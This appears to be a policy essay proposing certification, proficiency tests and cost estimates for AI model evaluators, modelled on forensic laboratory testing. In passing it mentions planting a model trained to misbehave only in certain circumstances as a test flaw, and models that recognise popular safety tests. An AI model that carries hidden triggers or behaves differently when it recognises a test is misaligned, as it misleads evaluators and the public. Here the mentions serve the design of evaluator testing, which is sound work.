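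These results do not show how much better people perform when they know they are being tested, because the examiners did not do the same cases in hidden and announced tests. Houston's hidden tests produced no false matches, while an announced test produced many, so a test's difficulty can matter more than its secrecy. The hidden tests did show how often examiners decline to answer, which is hard to learn from announced tests where most items have a clear answer.

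Better evidence supports keeping examiners unaware of each other's conclusions. In a European study that Scurich and Albright describe, the odds that a second examiner would disagree with the first were five times higher when the second did not know the first's answer. The study used real cases, so nobody could say which examiner was right. Even so, whoever marks an evaluator's test should not see another marker's score first.

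### How the tests could work in AI

The tests could use planted flaws, such as errors in a benchmark's answer key, scoring software that rejects correct answers in an unusual format, or a model trained to misbehave only in certain circumstances. Unlike test bullets, software can be copied exactly, so everyone can be tested on the same material.

The 2023 firearms test suggests some rules for designing these exercises. They should vary in difficulty, since a test that everyone passes cannot identify who needs help. Some should contain no flaw, so that evaluators do not assume there is one. The organisers should decide in advance when "not enough evidence" counts as a correct answer. It should count in some exercises, because Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be able to report it as a valid finding when a company withholds information.

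Hidden tests would be harder to arrange for AI evaluators than for crime laboratories. Evaluators usually know which company and model they are assessing, and nobody could pass off an invented model as a leading developer's new one. But an organisation's quality staff could plant a flaw in the data or scoring software for a real evaluation, then correct it before the report was finished. They would have to keep careful records, because a forgotten flaw could lead to a false finding about a real product.

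Failing one short test is a poor reason to take away a certificate. Suppose a test has ten equally difficult flaws and the pass mark is eight. An evaluator who finds 90 percent of such flaws on average would fail 7 percent of the time, and one who finds 70 percent would pass 38 percent of the time. If the certifying body combined three yearly tests and required 24 flaws out of 30, the better evaluator would fail about 3 percent of the time and the weaker one would pass 16 percent. A single bad result should therefore lead to training, and the renewal decision should use all three results.

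Even a well-designed test would cover only part of an evaluator's job. On questions where experts disagree, such as whether a model is safe to release, examiners could ask evaluators to defend a conclusion, then grade them on how they used the evidence without requiring a particular answer.

### Updates after events

Florida ties some engineers' continuing education to new editions of the building code. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar approach for audits of AI companies. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year, and again after a new release or serious incident. Software would monitor anything that changes constantly. A certifying body could likewise require evaluators to update their knowledge more often in areas that change faster.

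A requirement that evaluators update their training after new model releases would need to be selective. If five companies each released a model every two months and every release required an update, evaluators would face 30 updates a year. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus even on how large a change to an AI system should trigger a new review of that system.

A better trigger would be evidence that a common method no longer works. Researchers might find, for example, that models recognise a popular safety test, or that widely used scoring software has a fault. Kalkar and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the system being evaluated has not changed. The certifying body could notify evaluators and give them 60 days to complete a short exercise on the problem.

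Such a body might hesitate to announce that a method had failed, since doing so would cast doubt on evaluations by people it had certified. It could reduce this risk by letting any evaluator request a notice and publishing its reasons when it refused. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would give IVOs another reason to update their methods, because the state could revoke their licences if those methods became obsolete.

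### Objections to certifying evaluators

There may be too few evaluators to support a certificate. Testing would be expensive per person, and examiners would often know the people they examined. But a scheme can start small. *GITAD 2020* describes a free proficiency test in forensic genetics that began with eight laboratories and grew over 20 years to 58 institutions in Spain, Latin America and Asia. AI evaluators in different countries could also share tests. But 20 years is a long time to wait, and genetics laboratories had a clearer idea of what a correct result looked like than AI evaluators do.

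A burdensome certificate could also shrink the workforce. If it drove out 5 percent of 300 evaluators, the field would lose 15 people, perhaps including its only specialists in some dangerous subject. Studies of British doctors suggest this worry is reasonable. Asking only lead evaluators to recertify at first would limit these losses. Brundage and colleagues also propose recruiting more people by training and paying academics, many of whom already have the technical skills.

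Academics and independent researchers also have reason to object, because a certificate could exclude them. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* argues that outside evaluators bring a range of expertise that better reflects how people use AI. A doctor who notices that a chatbot gives wrong doses should not need a certificate to publish the finding. The requirement should apply to whoever signs an official evaluation, and the tests should be open to anyone, regardless of degree or employer.

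If a certificate became the usual qualification, companies could still use it as a reason to refuse access to critics who lacked one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, says its members base the timing and depth of outside assessments partly on the assessors' qualifications. Any law that recognised the certificate should leave other routes to access open.

Experienced evaluators may not want a certificate. One person told Groves and colleagues that many people already doing the work have plenty of expertise and do not need another credential. If experienced evaluators did not get certified, the certificate could become a sign of inexperience. Letting them qualify by passing the tests, without attending courses, would remove much of their reason to refuse.

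Capture by the AI industry is a more serious danger, because many of the people able to write the exam have worked for AI companies or hope to. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body's board to have many members from outside both AI development and auditing, and would let several governments appoint and remove members. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in a company they audit. Recent employees of AI companies could still contribute as specialists under someone else's direction.

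These rules address financial and career interests better than shared beliefs. If examiners and company staff have the same assumptions about risk, examiners may mistake agreement for competence. Scurich and Albright describe a similar problem in forensic tests that treat the majority's answer as correct, where an unusually skilled forensic examiner can lose marks for noticing what everyone else missed. Planted flaws help because whoever planted them knows they are there, regardless of what most evaluators think.

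The certificate might also give people more confidence than it should. A certified evaluator can apply a method perfectly and still reach a false conclusion if the method does not measure what people think it does. Groves and colleagues add that someone with a general certificate might wrongly believe themselves qualified to assess AI in finance or health care. Laws on outside assessment have also disappointed before. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools seems to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do.

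Listing the permitted kinds of work on the certificate would help, but readers also need to know how each evaluation was done. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, including some written by the developers. Twelve mentioned the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, and only three gave even minimal information on how the organisers had chosen or paid them. A certifying body could make these disclosures a condition of renewal. They would take little effort and would also help people judge evaluators who have no certificate.

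### Certifying people or organisations

Accountancy offers one argument for certifying organisations. *A new frontier*, in the Journal of Accountancy, argues for accountants as AI evaluators, noting that their licence requires them to have the right subject expertise on the team. The magazine belongs to the profession that would get the work, but an organisation does control things that an individual cannot, such as how securely it stores a developer's secrets and whether it depends on one client.

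An organisation keeps its accreditation when its best people leave and take their skills with them, at least until the next inspection. With individuals, a client can check who will do the work. The proposals by Kalkar et al. and Brundage et al. both cover people and organisations, which seems right. Certification could sensibly cover the skills of people who design evaluations and sign the results, while organisations are assessed on independence, security and record-keeping. Individual certificates should come first, since an organisation's accreditation could then depend partly on them.

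### A scheme for 300 evaluators

The following scheme is illustrative. The number of evaluators and all the prices are assumptions, and the trials of professional courses do not support any particular number of hours.

Each certificate would last three years. Every year, evaluators would complete 20 hours of education. Up to eight hours would be reserved for updates after events, and the rest would address weaknesses that their last test revealed. They would also take one announced proficiency test each year, which would last five hours including questions and feedback. They could use AI models in the test but would have to defend their conclusions in person, to make cheating harder.

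If each evaluator worked on six evaluations a year in teams of three, the 300 evaluators would complete 600 evaluations a year. If hidden tests equalled 5 percent of that number, as in Houston, there would be 30 a year, and each evaluator would face one about every three years.

To renew their certification, evaluators would need to have worked on at least two evaluations in three years, or published one that others could reproduce. An experienced evaluator from another organisation and a research-methods expert from outside the AI industry would review a work sample, the update record and three years of test results. The reviewers could recommend renewal, renewal for a narrower range of work, or a six-month delay. The certifying body would make the decision and hear appeals.

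| Item | Assumptions | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Courses | 20 hours each; $150 an hour for the evaluator's time and $50 an hour in fees | $1,200,000 |
| Announced tests | Five hours of the evaluator's time; two hours of an assessor's time at $200 an hour; four new versions a year at $40,000 each | $505,000 |
| Hidden tests | 30 cases at $6,000 each, plus ten hours for each of three evaluators | $315,000 |
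| Renewals | 100 a year, each taking three hours of the evaluator's time and four of assessors' time | $125,000 |
| Administration | Two staff, records and accreditation | $350,000 |
| Total | | $2,495,000 |

The scheme would cost about $8,300 per evaluator a year. Just over half of that is the value of the 29 hours each evaluator would spend on it. Announced tests and renewals would take 1,000 hours of assessors' time, or 25 hours each if 40 people shared the work. The total leaves out travel, first-time certification and income lost by people whose renewal is delayed.

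If the certifying body replaced half the course hours with more announced tests, whether this saved money would depend on how many tests it counted as equal to ten hours of courses.

| Version | Course hours a year | Announced tests a year | Total cost | Cost per evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original scheme | 20 | 1 | $2,495,000 | $8,317 |
| One extra test replaces ten hours | 10 | 2 | $2,400,000 | $8,000 |
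| Two extra tests replace ten hours | 10 | 3 | $2,905,000 | $9,683 |

With two extra tests, evaluators would spend as much time as before, but the cost would rise by 16 percent because tests need assessors and new material. With one extra test, they would save five hours each and the cost would fall by about 4 percent. For N evaluators and k extra tests, the change in cost is:

k × ($160,000 + $1,150 × N) − $2,000 × N

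The $160,000 pays for four new versions of the test, however many people take it. One extra test therefore saves money only if there are at least 189 evaluators. With 300 evaluators, the saving would disappear if each new version cost more than about $64,000.
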